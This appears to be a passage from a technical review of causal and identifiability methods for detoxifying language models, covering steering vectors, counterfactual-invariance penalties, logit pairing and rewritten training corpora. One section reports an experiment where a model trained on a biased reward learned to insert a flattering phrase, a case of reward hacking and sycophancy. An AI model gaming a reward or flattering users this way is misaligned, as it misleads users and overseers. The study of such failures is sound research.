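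Language models are not trained to find independent factors, and next-token prediction turns out to remove part of the ambiguity. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts generate both the text so far and the next token, that the text nearly determines the concepts, and that the possible next tokens are varied enough. They then show that the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores is approximately

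A × (log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts, given the text) + b,

where A is an unknown matrix and b a constant. So prediction can reduce an arbitrary nonlinear mixture to a linear one. That is a real gain, and it helps to explain why simple linear classifiers can read concepts from activations. But a rotation is itself linear, so the unknown matrix can still hide toxicity among other concepts. Liu and colleagues themselves turn to labels to find a concept's direction, and treat the result as an upper bound on what a method without labels could recover.

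### Pairs of texts

Two texts with the same content but different toxicity are enough to detect the rotation in the example. The texts differ only in z1 in the original coordinates, but in both u1 and u2 in the rotated ones. A learner told that only one factor differs can therefore reject the rotated coordinates.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a theorem in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. In their model, the two members of a pair share a random subset of independent factors, and the learner knows how many factors changed but not which. Given unlimited pairs and a smooth one-to-one generator, the learner can recover every factor, though not their order or scale. The theorem also requires that each factor have some chance of being the only one held fixed in both of two randomly drawn pairs.

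Detoxification pairs do not meet this condition, because toxicity changes in every pair while all the content factors stay fixed together. To satisfy the theorem, a researcher would have to add pairs of equally toxic texts about different subjects, and judging two texts equally toxic means labelling them.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied a case much closer to detoxification. One block of factors, which they call content, never changes within a pair, and another block, style, may change. They train an encoder to give both versions the same output while spreading its outputs as widely as possible. The first requirement excludes style, and the second prevents the encoder from discarding content. They prove that the result contains all the information about content and nothing else.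 It does not separate one content factor from another, and it does not recover style, but a detoxifier might not need either.

In simulations, the learned representation predicted content almost perfectly in every condition (R², the share of variance explained, was at least 0.98). Its R² for style was 0.07 when all factors were independent, but 0.80 when content influenced style and there were also correlations among the content factors and among the style factors. In the second case, even a representation that contains only content can predict much of the style. Similarly, a classifier may be able to predict toxicity from a supposedly clean representation because the topic alone is informative, so its success does not prove that the separation failed.

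The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous, but words are discrete. It also allows content to influence style but not the reverse. The assumption that matters most here is that the pairs hold content fixed, because "content" is defined as whatever the pairs do not change. The pairs therefore identify whatever the rewriter changed, which is toxicity only if the rewriter changed nothing else.

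In the two-factor example, a rewriter might lower the toxicity of each comment by 1 but also make it less political, moving the content by 1 towards football. The average difference between the versions then points exactly along u1. A researcher who removes that direction makes every mistake in the table, and the pairs contain no evidence of the error. If the content moves by only 0.3, removing the average difference leaves 8% of the variance of toxicity and removes 8% of the variance of content. Accidental changes are less dangerous if they vary in direction. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that they cancel when averaged over a diverse set of pairs. Consistent changes remain in the average, as when a rewriter softens the claim whenever they soften the tone.

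Holding content fixed is hard because a rewriter edits the finished text, not the factors behind it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found the same difficulty with images. They rendered scenes containing seven kinds of object and made pairs either by changing positions in the scene before rendering or by cropping the finished picture. When they changed positions, the learned representation identified the kind of object perfectly. When they cropped the picture, the score was 0.28 with large crops and 0.14, the chance level for seven classes, with small crops.

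More recently, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, used pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. They subtract one text's activations from the other's and train a small network to express the difference as a sum of as few concept changes as possible. If concepts correspond to directions in activation space, a wrong mixture needs more changes on average than the true concepts do, so this constraint selects the true ones. The method cannot separate concepts that always change together. For example, if every polite rewrite also weakens the claim, it will return a single direction for politeness and claim strength.

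Joshi and colleagues scored each method by how closely its coordinates matched the true concepts, with 1 as a perfect match. On the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, their method did best where labels would seem least necessary and less well on real text:

| Data | Their method | Ordinary sparse autoencoders | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
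| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks single activation vectors, rather than differences between them, into a few learned directions, and it has no such guarantee. The method that uses differences has a large advantage over it on the correlated word pairs but almost none on refusal, where using labels works far better than either. Toxicity was not among the concepts tested, but it probably resembles refusal more than it does the simple word pairs. Even simple pairs must be made with care. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) recovers directions for gender, plurality, comparison, tense and negation, with average correlations above 0.86 within each category, but still describes choosing words that change one concept cleanly as non-trivial.

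### Filtered collections

Rajendran and colleagues start from whole collections of text instead of pairs. They propose identifying only the concepts of interest and leaving everything else in the text unresolved. For n concepts they need n + 2 collections, one unfiltered and the others filtered by concept, so five concepts require seven. Recovering all the hidden factors usually requires about as many collections as there are factors, perhaps a thousand. Toxicity alone requires three: a general sample of comments, a sample selected for one level of toxicity, and a sample selected for another.

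The procedure depends on comparing a filtered collection with the unfiltered one. Suppose that raters judge toxicity with normally distributed error of variance σ², and that the researcher keeps comments rated at level b. Then the log of the ratio between the two densities is

−(z1 − b)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

Content does not appear in the expression for the ratio. Toxic comments may well be more political than others, but that correlation exists in both collections, so it cancels. A network trained to tell the collections apart must learn this expression. Repeating the process at a second level of toxicity and subtracting one result from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves a linear function of z1.

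This requires a filter that acts only on toxicity. The political search terms in the earlier example also filter on topic, so the ratio contains z2 and the recovered "toxicity" mixes toxicity with topic. The sampling problems of abuse datasets are therefore also identifiability problems, and collecting more data in the same way will not solve them.

Even with a perfect measure of toxicity, we would not know how to edit a text. There are many ways to lower z1 by one unit, with different effects on everything else, and toxicity labels do not show which of them leaves the content unchanged. Clean pairs identify this edit because each pair is an example of it.

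Rajendran and colleagues tested their own intervention for truthfulness on LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They averaged the differences in activations between true and false answers, giving more weight to questions similar to the one being asked, and added the result to the model's activations. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, but the model's prediction loss also rose, from 2.16 to 2.61 (a perplexity increase from 8.7 to 13.6). A random direction left both almost unchanged, at 25.8% and 2.19. The chosen direction therefore affected truthfulness, but it also affected much else, even though the researchers had extracted it from pairs of true and false answers.

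### Are steering vectors identifiable?

A steering vector is usually the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts, and researchers often take it to be the model's internal representation of a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that its effect on output cannot justify this reading. Let h be the activations at some layer, v the steering vector and α its strength. For small changes, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens are approximately

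scores(h + αv) ≈ scores(h) + αJv,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of sensitivities of each score to each activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Unless the null space is empty, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and observing outputs cannot single one out.

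Venkatesh and Kurapath's result is compatible with that of Joshi and colleagues because the two papers address different questions. Joshi and colleagues observe the activations and ask how they move when a concept changes, while Venkatesh and Kurapath ask which vector one could infer from the outputs.

The algebra is sound, but it does not show how large the null space is. J has far more rows than columns, because the vocabulary is larger than the layer, so it may have no null space. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of activation space is inert, but they measure how activations vary over 200 prompts, not how outputs respond to activations. With one activation vector per prompt, the activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of a 4,096-dimensional layer would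 show no variation even if it affected the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions in which activations do not vary are the ones that do not affect outputs.

They tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), but not toxicity, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers rate the outputs for 100 new prompts. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two means divided by the spread of the scores, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

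How surprising these figures are depends on the length of the added vector relative to v. The added vector had length 1, while v kept its natural length, which the paper does not give. If v had length 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees, too little to expect much change in the output. In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as v had moved them, so the directions tested are not in the null space.

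Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the perpendicular vector moved the scores less than switching from v to a random vector of the same length did, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But the ratio would be about 0.71 even if every direction mattered equally, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so the switch covers about √2 times the distance. All five ratios for Qwen are close to that value. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is some sign that it has inert directions.

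Weak steering would also produce small differences. If v raised formality by only 0.15 on the same scale, even the effect of removing v would count as negligible. The paper's tables do not compare the classifiers' ratings with and without steering, so they cannot rule this out, and the experiment with two extraction methods makes it a serious possibility. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with the direction in which activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, yet the ratings under the two vectors differed by at most about 0.25. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where the second vector points partly opposite to v. If components perpendicular to v really do nothing, the second vector should push sentiment the wrong way at about half v's strength. Similar ratings would then mean that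 neither vector moved sentiment very much.

Not all the differences were small. Across 50 random directions, the mean Cohen's d reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen, and some values were about 0.7 in a test with several types of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values near 0.7 to noisy classifiers, although Cohen's d already divides by the spread of the ratings.

When detoxification only adds a vector, a truly inert direction v₀ is harmless because v and v + v₀ produce the same outputs. It can cause errors in projection, which measures how much of the vector is present in the activations and subtracts that amount, because the measurement includes v₀. Suppose the output depends only on a first coordinate, toxicity, while a second coordinate records the topic without affecting the output at this point. Projecting out (1, 1) instead of (1, 0) takes activations of (2, 2), the political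 comments in the table, to (0, 0), but leaves those of (2, −2), the football comments, unchanged. The error comes from the topic component, which no steering experiment could have detected.

The more common danger is probably a direction that doesn't affect the measured trait but does affect others. Two vectors can lower a toxicity score equally while changing the rest of the output in different ways, as the perpendicular vectors evidently did. Tests of content and capability can distinguish such vectors when toxicity scores cannot, and the better vector is the one that changes content and capability less.

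## Does training for counterfactual invariance remove the dependence?

A researcher can train a model to keep its output the same when a chosen attribute changes, instead of looking for the direction in which the model stores toxicity. For detoxification, a toxicity scorer trained to ignore topic and identity terms can guide a language model away from abuse without also steering it away from particular subjects or groups. A model that performs some other task can also be trained to ignore toxicity. In experiments, this training usually weakens the output's dependence on the attribute, at least for the kinds of change that researchers have tested. It is not guaranteed to remove the dependence, and most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text.

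### The definition and what follows from it

Veitch and colleagues write X for a text, Y for the label that a model has to predict, and Z for the attribute that the prediction should ignore. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases of probability zero. If Z is the topic, for example, an invariant toxicity score stays the same when an equally angry writer turns from politics to gardening.

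We only ever observe one text of each such pair, so we cannot check the definition on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues get around this with the division of the text described earlier. An invariant predictor can use only the part that the attribute leaves unaffected. The causal graph shows how this unaffected part relates to the attribute in ordinary data, and from this they prove what every invariant predictor must satisfy:

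- If the label causes the text, f(X) is independent of Z among texts with the same label.
- If the text causes the label and a confounder links label and attribute, f(X) is independent of Z overall.
- If the text causes the label and selection links label and attribute, f(X) is independent of Z among texts with the same label. This case requires the link to be purely spurious, which means that once we know Z, the unaffected part contains everything that the text can tell us about the label.

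The first two cases differ in the direction of causation between the label and the text. When the label causes the text, the unaffected part carries information about the label, which is correlated with the attribute. An invariant predictor will therefore correlate with the attribute until we condition on the label. When the text causes the label, the unaffected part and the confounder are separate causes of the label. They are independent of each other, but conditioning on the label, their common effect, would create a correlation between them.

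### Two penalties

The theorem suggests a way to train without counterfactual pairs, which is to penalise a model whenever its predictions violate the required independence. Veitch and colleagues measure violations by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. To compute it, we need a similarity function that is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two sets of scores A and B,

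MMD² = mean similarity within A + mean similarity within B − 2 × mean similarity between A and B.

With enough data, this is zero only if both sets come from the same distribution. For an attribute with two values, the penalties are

- marginal: MMD between the predictions for texts with Z = 0 and those for texts with Z = 1;
- conditional: the same comparison made separately among texts with Y = 0 and among texts with Y = 1, with the two results added.

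Training then goes as follows:

1. Decide from the history of the data which causal graph applies, and choose the marginal penalty for a text that causes its label under confounding, or the conditional penalty in the other cases.
2. Record the attribute, or a stand-in for it, for every training text.
3. For each batch of texts (1,024 in these experiments), compute the predictions and the ordinary prediction loss.
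4. Group the predictions by attribute, and also by label for the conditional penalty, and compute the MMD between the groups.
5. Add λ times the penalty to the loss and update the weights. Repeat the whole training with different values of λ, here between 0 and 128.

*Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019) had already proposed the conditional penalty for one of the two labels. Its penalty compares two groups only among negative examples, which for a toxicity classifier would be the non-toxic comments.

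The choice of penalty determines whether a perfect toxicity classifier is penalized. In the version of the 2,000-comment example where a researcher used political search terms to find the toxic comments, a perfect classifier flags 73% of the political comments and 22% of the others, because those are the shares that are toxic. Its conditional penalty is zero because it flags every toxic comment and no harmless ones, whatever the topic, but its marginal penalty is large. To bring the marginal penalty to zero, a classifier would have to flag equal shares of both groups, which means at least 455 mistakes and an accuracy of no more than 77%.

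### Tests with BERT

The original experiments, from 2021, used BERT, an early language model that researchers adapt to classification. In the first, Veitch and colleagues added the attribute themselves. They flipped a coin for each of 100,000 Amazon clothing reviews to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then kept a subset in which the coin matched the label (a good or bad star rating) only 30% of the time, which made the suffix useful for predicting the rating but irrelevant to it. Swapping the suffixes gives the exact counterfactual, so they could count how often the swap changed the predicted rating.

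A reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty is the right one. That penalty reduced label flips to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced them to 2.8% at best, and using it to reduce the dependence made the classifier much less accurate.

The second set of experiments used natural reviews, with sentiment as the attribute. One model predicted whether readers would vote a review helpful, where the text causes the label. Another predicted whether the product belonged to the category "Clothing", where the label causes the text. The researchers tested both by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In each case, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. For the product category, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they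 were with no penalty.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under conditions similar to those of the theorem, the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor when the correlation between label and attribute changes. Their results on the reviews support this. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the correlation changed, and the helpfulness predictor was worse than chance when the correlation was reversed. With the matching penalty, accuracy was slightly lower on data like the training set but fell much less as the correlation changed. In a further test, on pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, too strong a penalty produced a model that was perfectly invariant but useless, because it gave the same answer to every input.

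### Passing the test without being invariant

The theorem implies that an invariant predictor must satisfy the independence, but satisfying the independence does not guarantee invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how much weaker the independence condition is.

Their simplest case has a binary attribute Z and a binary output Y that may depend on it. To make it concrete, let Z be the tone of a review, polite (0) or rude (1), and let Y be a model's verdict, unhelpful (0) or helpful (1). Whatever else is in the review, it can make the verdict respond to tone in only four ways. Suppose that the model calls exactly half of the polite reviews and half of the rude ones unhelpful, so p = 0.5 in both groups and verdict and tone are independent. The four ways must then have these probabilities, for some number λ between 0 and 0.5 (unrelated to the weight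 of the penalty):

| Response to tone | Verdict if polite | Verdict if rude | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unhelpful | 0 | 0 | λ |
| Always helpful | 1 | 1 | λ |
| Helpful only if rude | 0 | 1 | 0.5 − λ |
| Helpful only if polite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 − λ |

Among polite reviews, the share with verdict 0 is λ + (0.5 − λ) = 0.5, and the same holds among rude ones. So λ cancels, and no amount of data on tone and verdict can reveal it. But the probability that a review would get the same verdict in either tone is

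P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = λ + λ = 2λ,

which can be anything from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5 the model ignores tone completely. At λ = 0 every verdict flips when the tone changes. A model would behave in this second way if it called polite reviews of shoes and rude reviews of hats helpful, and half of the reviews in each tone were about shoes. Its marginal penalty would be zero.

A researcher who also recorded the product would detect the problem in this particular model, because the verdict depends on tone among reviews of shoes. But Fawkes and Evans prove that the problem is general. No set of independences implies any lower bound on how often the output stays the same, even for a binary output. They also show that, among discrete models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, just as the single value λ = 0.5 takes up no length in the interval from 0 to 0.5. This second result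 concerns only exact invariance, and a model with λ = 0.49 would give the same verdict in 98% of cases, which would satisfy most people. The lack of any bound is the more serious objection, because we can't determine from a low penalty alone where in the interval a model lies.

### When every word depends on toxicity

Fawkes and Evans also show a result that bears directly on text. For almost all discrete causal models, a function is counterfactually invariant only if Z influences none of its inputs, directly or indirectly. If Z influences every input, only constant functions are invariant.

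An angry writer may choose every word differently from a calm one, and may also use different word order and punctuation. If the words are the inputs and toxicity is Z, the only predictor exactly invariant to toxicity is almost always one that gives the same output for every text. In the terms used by Veitch and colleagues, the part of the text that toxicity doesn't affect would be empty.

Fawkes and Evans give an exception to "almost always". Let X = 2Z + N, where Z and N are each 0 or 1. Z influences X, but whether X is odd or even depends only on N. Suppose Z is a comment's tone and N is the claim it makes, so that X numbers four comments: polite criticism (0), polite praise (1), rude criticism (2) and rude praise (3). Changing the tone changes the whole comment, but a reader can still recover the claim. Tone and content would be separable in this sense, as in the comment about the damn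 stupid plan.

Such exceptions have measure zero among all possible models because a small disturbance destroys them. If one critic in a hundred also softens the claim when adopting a polite tone, a function that reads off the claim changes its output for that critic and is no longer exactly invariant, although it is still invariant for the other 99. But people deliberately say the same thing in different tones, so language is not like a model with parameters drawn at random. The theorem therefore makes exact invariance to toxicity implausible without ruling out a useful approximation. How good the approximation can be depends on how often a change of tone changes the claim, which is an empirical question.

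### How much the objection matters in practice

Veitch and colleagues themselves call the independence necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, for two reasons. First, the penalty compares distributions, while invariance concerns individual texts. Second, a prediction can be independent of an attribute that influences it, for instance if the training data lack some values of the attribute. They regard the independence as the closest substitute for invariance that ordinary data can provide, and point out that enforcing it reduced violations in their experiments.

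Both sides can be right, because Fawkes and Evans describe what is possible and the experiments show what training tends to produce. A classifier that has learned to use "thexxxxx" as a clue can lower the penalty by no longer using it, which is probably easier than learning a rule as contrived as the one about shoes and hats. But the experiments only swapped suffixes and adjectives. Changing the tone of a whole comment is a much larger change, and it is unknown whether the penalty would still work there.

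A similar dispute exists in fairness research, where Z is a person's race or sex and counterfactual invariance is called counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify causal settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a simple group-level statistic, which can therefore sometimes serve as a test. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies to a broader claim of equivalence. He accepts that the notions coincide under strong causal assumptions, but gives examples in which a predictor easily treats groups equally on average and still violates counterfactual fairness. For toxicity, the lesson is to use the penalty in training if no pairs are available, and then to measure invariance on at least a few hundred pairs.

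### Penalising differences between pairs

A researcher who can make the counterfactual texts does not need the independence at all. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this for toxicity classifiers and identity terms. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. To correct this, they swap one identity term for another and add the resulting difference to the loss:

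total loss = prediction loss + λ × mean of |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where x is a comment, x′ the same comment with another identity term, and g the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability (the logit). They call the method counterfactual logit pairing.

They trained a small neural network on 160,000 Wikipedia comments with 35 identity terms, and kept 12 terms out of the training swaps. They then measured how much the predicted probability changed on average when they swapped terms in short comments from another forum.

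| Training | Gap on non-toxic comments, training terms | Gap on non-toxic comments, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Training almost eliminated the dependence on the listed terms, and every method ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones about equally well (AUC 0.962 to 0.964). Most of the dependence on unlisted terms remained, because the network had only learned to treat the listed terms as near-synonyms. The average cosine similarity between the word vectors of identity terms rose from 0.25 to 0.87.

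Treating identity terms as near-synonyms can also make a classifier miss toxic comments. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier ought to distinguish such pairs, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, and that none of the 20 did. Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments did not help, because the word vectors converged anyway and the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

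Swapping a single word is also a crude way to change the group a comment is about. Garg and colleagues note that "Christians go to church" should become "Jews go to temple", which takes two changes. The method therefore makes a classifier invariant to particular words, which is a weaker property than invariance to the group.

Even so, swapping identity terms can correct misleading statistics. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested recent language models as hate-speech classifiers. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. When the tests controlled for everything but the identity term, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from differences in the kinds of sentence the benchmark uses to mention each group. Differences in how often the classifiers missed real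 hate speech mostly remained under the same control, so they seem to depend on the identity itself.

### Subtracting the direct effect of a word

Full invariance to a word throws away useful information if the word sometimes does contribute to an insult. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, try to remove only the misleading part of its influence. They start from a published list of words that classifiers tend to associate with toxicity, including identity terms, slurs and swearwords, and assume a graph with two paths:

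- listed words → verdict
- listed words → words combined with context → verdict

The first path is the prejudice that a word is toxic wherever it occurs. The second is legitimate, because it takes account of how the writer uses the word. (The sentence as a whole also influences the verdict by a path of its own.)

Their classifier has a separate branch for each path. One branch receives only the listed words b, another the sentence x, and the third a combination e of the two. During training, all three contribute to the score. To classify a new comment, they compute the score twice, once normally and once with the sentence and combination branches fixed at constants x\* and e\*, so that only the listed words can affect it. The final score is the difference:

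debiased score = Y(e, x, b) − Y(e\*, x\*, b).

The second term is what the classifier would have said from the words alone, and subtracting it removes their direct effect.

With a RoBERTa-base classifier on a tweet dataset, the method reduced the false positive rate for tweets containing neutral identity terms such as "gay" from 8.40% to 2.85%, while overall accuracy stayed at 94%. A version with only the combination branch and no subtraction still had a rate of 7.64%, which suggests that the subtraction matters more than the extra attention to context.

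However, F1 on the same tweets, a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, fell from 90.10 to 85.91. Since there were fewer false alarms, the classifier must have missed more of the toxic tweets. Garg and colleagues found the same trade-off, which Lu and colleagues designed their method to avoid. The evidence is too thin to judge the effect on tweets with slurs that the writer did not mean offensively. With BERT, the false positive rate on these tweets fell from 85.71% to 78.57%. These rates equal 12/14 and 11/14, so the improvement may be a single tweet.

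Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed word list may not match the words to which a classifier has attached a bias, and that they did not study bias against whole dialects. Also, the two paths are branches that they built into the network, and nothing ensures that the bias stays in the branch meant for it. They stop the word-only branch from training the shared part of the network, but the sentence branch receives the same words and could learn the same association.

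### From a better scorer to a better generator

An unbiased scorer helps with detoxification only if it works on text written by a language model. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this for filtering, which discards toxic outputs, in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*. They sought a slightly different invariance from the counterfactual kind. They divided the training comments into groups, called environments, and looked for a classifier equally valid in all of them. One of their three methods uses an MMD penalty.

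When Zheng and colleagues planted an artificial clue in the comments, the invariant classifiers performed better once the clue became misleading. In a harder, more realistic test, they trained BERT on comments from news sites and applied it to human-labelled text by GPT-3. Ordinary training gave an F1 of 0.54 (where 1 is perfect) on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, and 0.16 on a second set, in which the prompts asked for offensive statements by people in various professions. When they chose the strength of the penalty using only the training comments, no invariance method significantly improved on these results. When they chose it using labelled samples of GPT-3's output, one method reduced the prediction loss on the second set from 1.02 to 0.69, but F1 was still only 0.18. A researcher who has such samples could also train on them directly.

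The other way to use a scorer is as a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses with high rewards. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) uses a toxicity classifier with reduced identity bias as the reward for training a language model. It reports less toxic output than earlier methods, including on prompts that mention social identities. But its classifier is less biased because it learned several tasks at once, not because of a causal penalty, so the result supports the general strategy more than it supports counterfactual invariance.

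Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied Veitch and colleagues' penalties to reward models, using Llama-3 8B. They sorted responses into bins by an attribute such as length and penalised the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the rewards in different bins. They tried the marginal penalty and a conditional one, which compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

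In their clearest experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained a language model on the resulting rewards and counted the prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. This happened for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The theorem explains this order. Because the phrase appears more often in better answers, even a reward model that ignores it will give higher average rewards to responses that contain it, and the marginal penalty applies to that model too.

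The other results were more mixed. In tests of whether a person's race, sex or age changes a decision, the average effect fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the marginal one. In sentiment classification of film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias associated with the word "music" from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy on reviews that mention music dropped from 74% to 56%. On restaurant reviews, the same penalty improved both.

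Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested flattery, length, concepts and discrimination, but not toxicity. Related work has similar targets. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train on responses that a language model has altered. Some alterations change a quality that matters, while others mainly change features that do not matter and are labelled as ties. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts and checks its invariance to length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead strengthens the influence of the prompt's intention on the reward. A reward model for detoxification should remain sensitive to toxicity, which is a good reason to prefer one response to another, but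 be invariant to the groups and topics that a response mentions. The discrimination test comes closest to testing that invariance.

### Invariance in the generator itself

Even an unbiased reward may not be enough to remove the dependence, according to an experiment that trained invariance into the language model directly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as female or male, or as black or white. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on prompts without people in them. This model treated the two versions of a prompt alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful. It also widened the differences between its responses to the two versions, partly because the reward model scored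 identical responses higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

One method penalises any difference between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on multiple-choice tests of bias but poorly on free text, where the two responses began alike and then diverged. It also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" for "he". The method that did best on free text, as judged by a panel of language models, compares average rewards. It swaps the demographic words in the responses to one prompt, then scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, so that any tendency of the reward model to score one prompt higher cancels out. All four methods slowed the growth of bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none stopped bias from growing.

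Demir and colleagues measured demographic bias, but two of their findings probably apply to toxicity too. Later training can reintroduce a dependence that an earlier stage had avoided, and a test that reduces each response to a single choice can miss that dependence.

### A model that ignores toxicity

There is much less evidence on the second use, a model that performs its task the same way whether or not the input is toxic. The nearest test is Veitch and colleagues' helpfulness predictor, which learned to depend less on whether a review was positive or negative. A comparable model for toxicity would give the same answer to an arithmetic problem, or assign the same topic to a comment, however rude the wording. Invariance is the right goal for such tasks because the correct answer doesn't depend on tone.

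Counterfactual invariance to tone is the wrong goal for predicting the next word. The tone of a text helps determine its next word, so a model that ignored tone would predict less well and its perplexity would rise. Invariance to the toxicity of a prompt also would not make the output civil, since a model that answered every prompt, rude or polite, with the same insult would satisfy the definition. Training for invariance can protect a capability from toxicity in the input, but reducing toxicity in the output still requires a scorer or examples of what the civil version of a text would look like.

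## Does training on rewritten text remove toxicity and nothing else?

If a corpus is rewritten so that every toxic comment has a civil version that makes the same point about the same subject, a model trained on both versions cannot use the subject to predict the tone. In practice, people and language models often change a comment's claim or target along with its tone, and models trained on their rewrites can learn those changes too. Even so, training on rewritten text has cut toxic output by more than half in most of the generators tested.

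### Balancing a corpus or rewriting it

Interventional augmentation sets an attribute at random across a corpus. For the 2,000 comments in which 73% of the political ones and 22% of the others are toxic, we could keep each comment's topic, toss a coin to decide its tone, and have someone write a new comment with that topic and tone. The new texts then come from P(text | do(toxicity = t)). Counterfactual augmentation instead rewrites each original comment as it would have been with the other tone, changing only its toxicity.

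| Corpus | Toxic, political | Toxic, other | Civil, political | Civil, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| Surplus comments discarded | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Tone set by coin toss (expected) | 550 | 450 | 550 | 450 |
| Originals plus a rewrite of each | 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 | 900 |
| Toxic comments deleted | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Toxic comments replaced by civil rewrites | 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 900 |

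After the coin toss, half of the political comments are toxic and so are half of the others, so topic no longer helps to predict toxicity. Adding a rewrite of each comment has the same effect. Discarding surplus comments does too, but it removes half of the corpus and works only for recorded attributes. If toxic comments also tend to be shorter than civil ones on the same topic, discarding comments to balance topic leaves that correlation in place. Rewriting balances length, author and every other feature that the rewriter leaves unchanged, without anyone having to list them. It also keeps each comment's claim the same, whereas people who write new comments to order may make harsher claims when assigned a toxic one.

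A classifier needs both toxic and civil examples, but a generator should imitate only the civil ones. Deleting the toxic comments would reduce politics from 55% of the text to 30%, the same loss of content that filtering causes. Replacing them with civil rewrites keeps politics at 55%.

### Edits by people

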